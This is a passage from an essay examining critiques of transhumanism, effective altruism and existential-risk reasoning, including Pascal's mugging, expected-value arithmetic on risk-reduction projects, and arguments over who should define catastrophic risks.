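These documents show that some transhumanists discussed how to become respectable, that they kept their long-term hopes when they changed their tone, and that money given for safety and other good causes also paid for technologies they had always wanted. They do not show that anyone set up effective altruism as a disguise. Hughes was advising transhumanists seven years before effective altruism began to take shape, and he may have recommended safety because he thought it was right as well as popular. Gleiberman cites another of her own papers for the claim that work on poverty was "merely a stepping stone". She acknowledges that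 effective altruists hold diverse views and that any harm their grants did may have been inadvertent.

The idea of inoculation is also hard to test because both enthusiasm for AI and alarm about it count as promotion, so nothing a transhumanist said could count against the theory. Yudkowsky's career still fits the theory poorly, since calling for a halt to AI research is an unlikely way to promote it. In 1999, he openly wanted to build AI as fast as possible and said little about its dangers. Now he talks about little else and wants the research stopped, though he may still hope for a good superintelligence one day, as Soares did in 2018.

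Gleiberman's claims about effects are better supported, and they can be true even if everyone involved was sincere. The grant to OpenAI was supposed to make AI safer, but the company's later release of ChatGPT set off a race among its competitors.

She also borrows a useful criticism from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who described a habit of sliding from "if" to "then". A writer supposes that a technology might arrive, works out the problems it would cause, and is soon asking for money to solve them as if its arrival were settled. Yudkowsky's deadline for AI is a clear example, since it rested on a guess about when somebody would build an assembler. Gleiberman's own example is less convincing. She cites Bostrom, who wrote in 2003 that nobody had grounds to dismiss the possibility of greater-than-human machine intelligence within fifty years. That claim looks modest twenty-three years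 later, when AI systems are proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations.

### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

Some critics focus more on the reasoning behind these ideas than on their origins. In an essay on the IEET website, the sociologist Steve Fuller compared existential risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a doubter should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is eternal. If the stakes are large enough, even a very small probability seems to justify almost any sacrifice.

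A recent satire applied expected-value reasoning to the old plan to build Friendly AI before gray goo arrived. It multiplies Bostrom's figure of 10^52 possible future lives by a 10^-40 chance of saving them, which gives 10^12, or a trillion lives. At $3,000 each, roughly what a good charity spends to save a life, donors should be willing to pay $3 quadrillion. The satirist then claims a chance of at least 10^-48 of personally building Friendly AI within ten or twenty years, on a budget of $1 million a year. By the same reasoning, this absurd offer would save 10,000 lives on average for $10 million to $20 million, or $1,000 to $2,000 each, which is cheaper than the charity.

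Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story about a stranger who promises immense happiness or threatens immense suffering to get someone to do what he asks. Brennan says they treat it as a paradox and try to resolve it. Beard and Torres think effective altruists have tended to repeat such calculations uncritically, and suggest that a conclusion this strange may be a reason to reject the premises.

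The usual reply is that people who feared these technologies never thought the probabilities were tiny. Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance in 1999, and Bostrom put existential disaster at 25 per cent or more. According to Hear This Idea, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord more recently estimated a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years, and one in six from all causes. Brennan points out that no significant number of people have changed how they live because of a one-in-a-billion chance of advanced AI. If the danger is anywhere near one in ten, protecting people already alive is reason enough to act.

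This only partly answers the satire. Bostrom's own arithmetic did use a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, and the chance of a disaster differs from the chance that a particular project will prevent it. Suppose a project costs $10 million and we count only the eight billion people now alive.

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Living people saved, on average | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
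| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $125 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $1,250 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $12,500 |

Compared with a charity that saves a life for $3,000, the project is a bargain in the first two rows and a poor choice in the third. Nobody can tell whether a research project has a one-in-a-million or a one-in-ten-million chance of saving the world. Donors who also count future lives don't need to know, because the project is then the better choice in every row, but their reasoning is again open to the satirist's objection.

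The problem with the large estimates is that they are personal judgements. Yudkowsky's figure depended mostly on a nanowar that did not happen, which shows that a thoughtful person can reach a very high number with little to support it. This one failure does not discredit every later estimate, and the evidence about AI in 2026 is far better than the evidence about assemblers ever was.

Fuller wanted people to plan for recovery instead. He claimed that humans lack the power to annihilate themselves but are strong enough to rebuild, and he recommended the approach of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who studied how to carry on after a nuclear war. Such preparations are useful even if the war never comes. But Fuller gave no support for his claim that humans cannot annihilate themselves, which is the point in dispute, and a plan for rebuilding is no use if nobody survives.

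### Who gets to define the risks

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were existential risk researchers when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that the field's leading approach ties a question that concerns all of humanity to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and longtermism, which few people accept. They object that this lets a small group with unusual values decide what counts as a catastrophe, which dangers deserve money and how much the public should give up to avoid them. They want a more diverse group of researchers and a role for ordinary citizens in decisions about risk.

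Their argument is strongest on questions of value. Nobody can use expertise in physics or computing to show that Bostrom was right to count a contented world without new technology as a disaster, so there is no good reason to leave that judgment to experts. Experts shouldn't decide alone on his case for pre-emptive strikes either, since the people who would suffer in a war have a claim to be asked.

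Public deliberation is less help with questions of fact. A citizens' assembly could not have told Drexler whether assemblers were possible, and the public can be as wrong about a danger as the members of any mailing list. Longtermists can also correctly reply that people not yet born, the largest group with an interest in the outcome, have no vote in any democracy, though those people have not chosen longtermists to represent them either.
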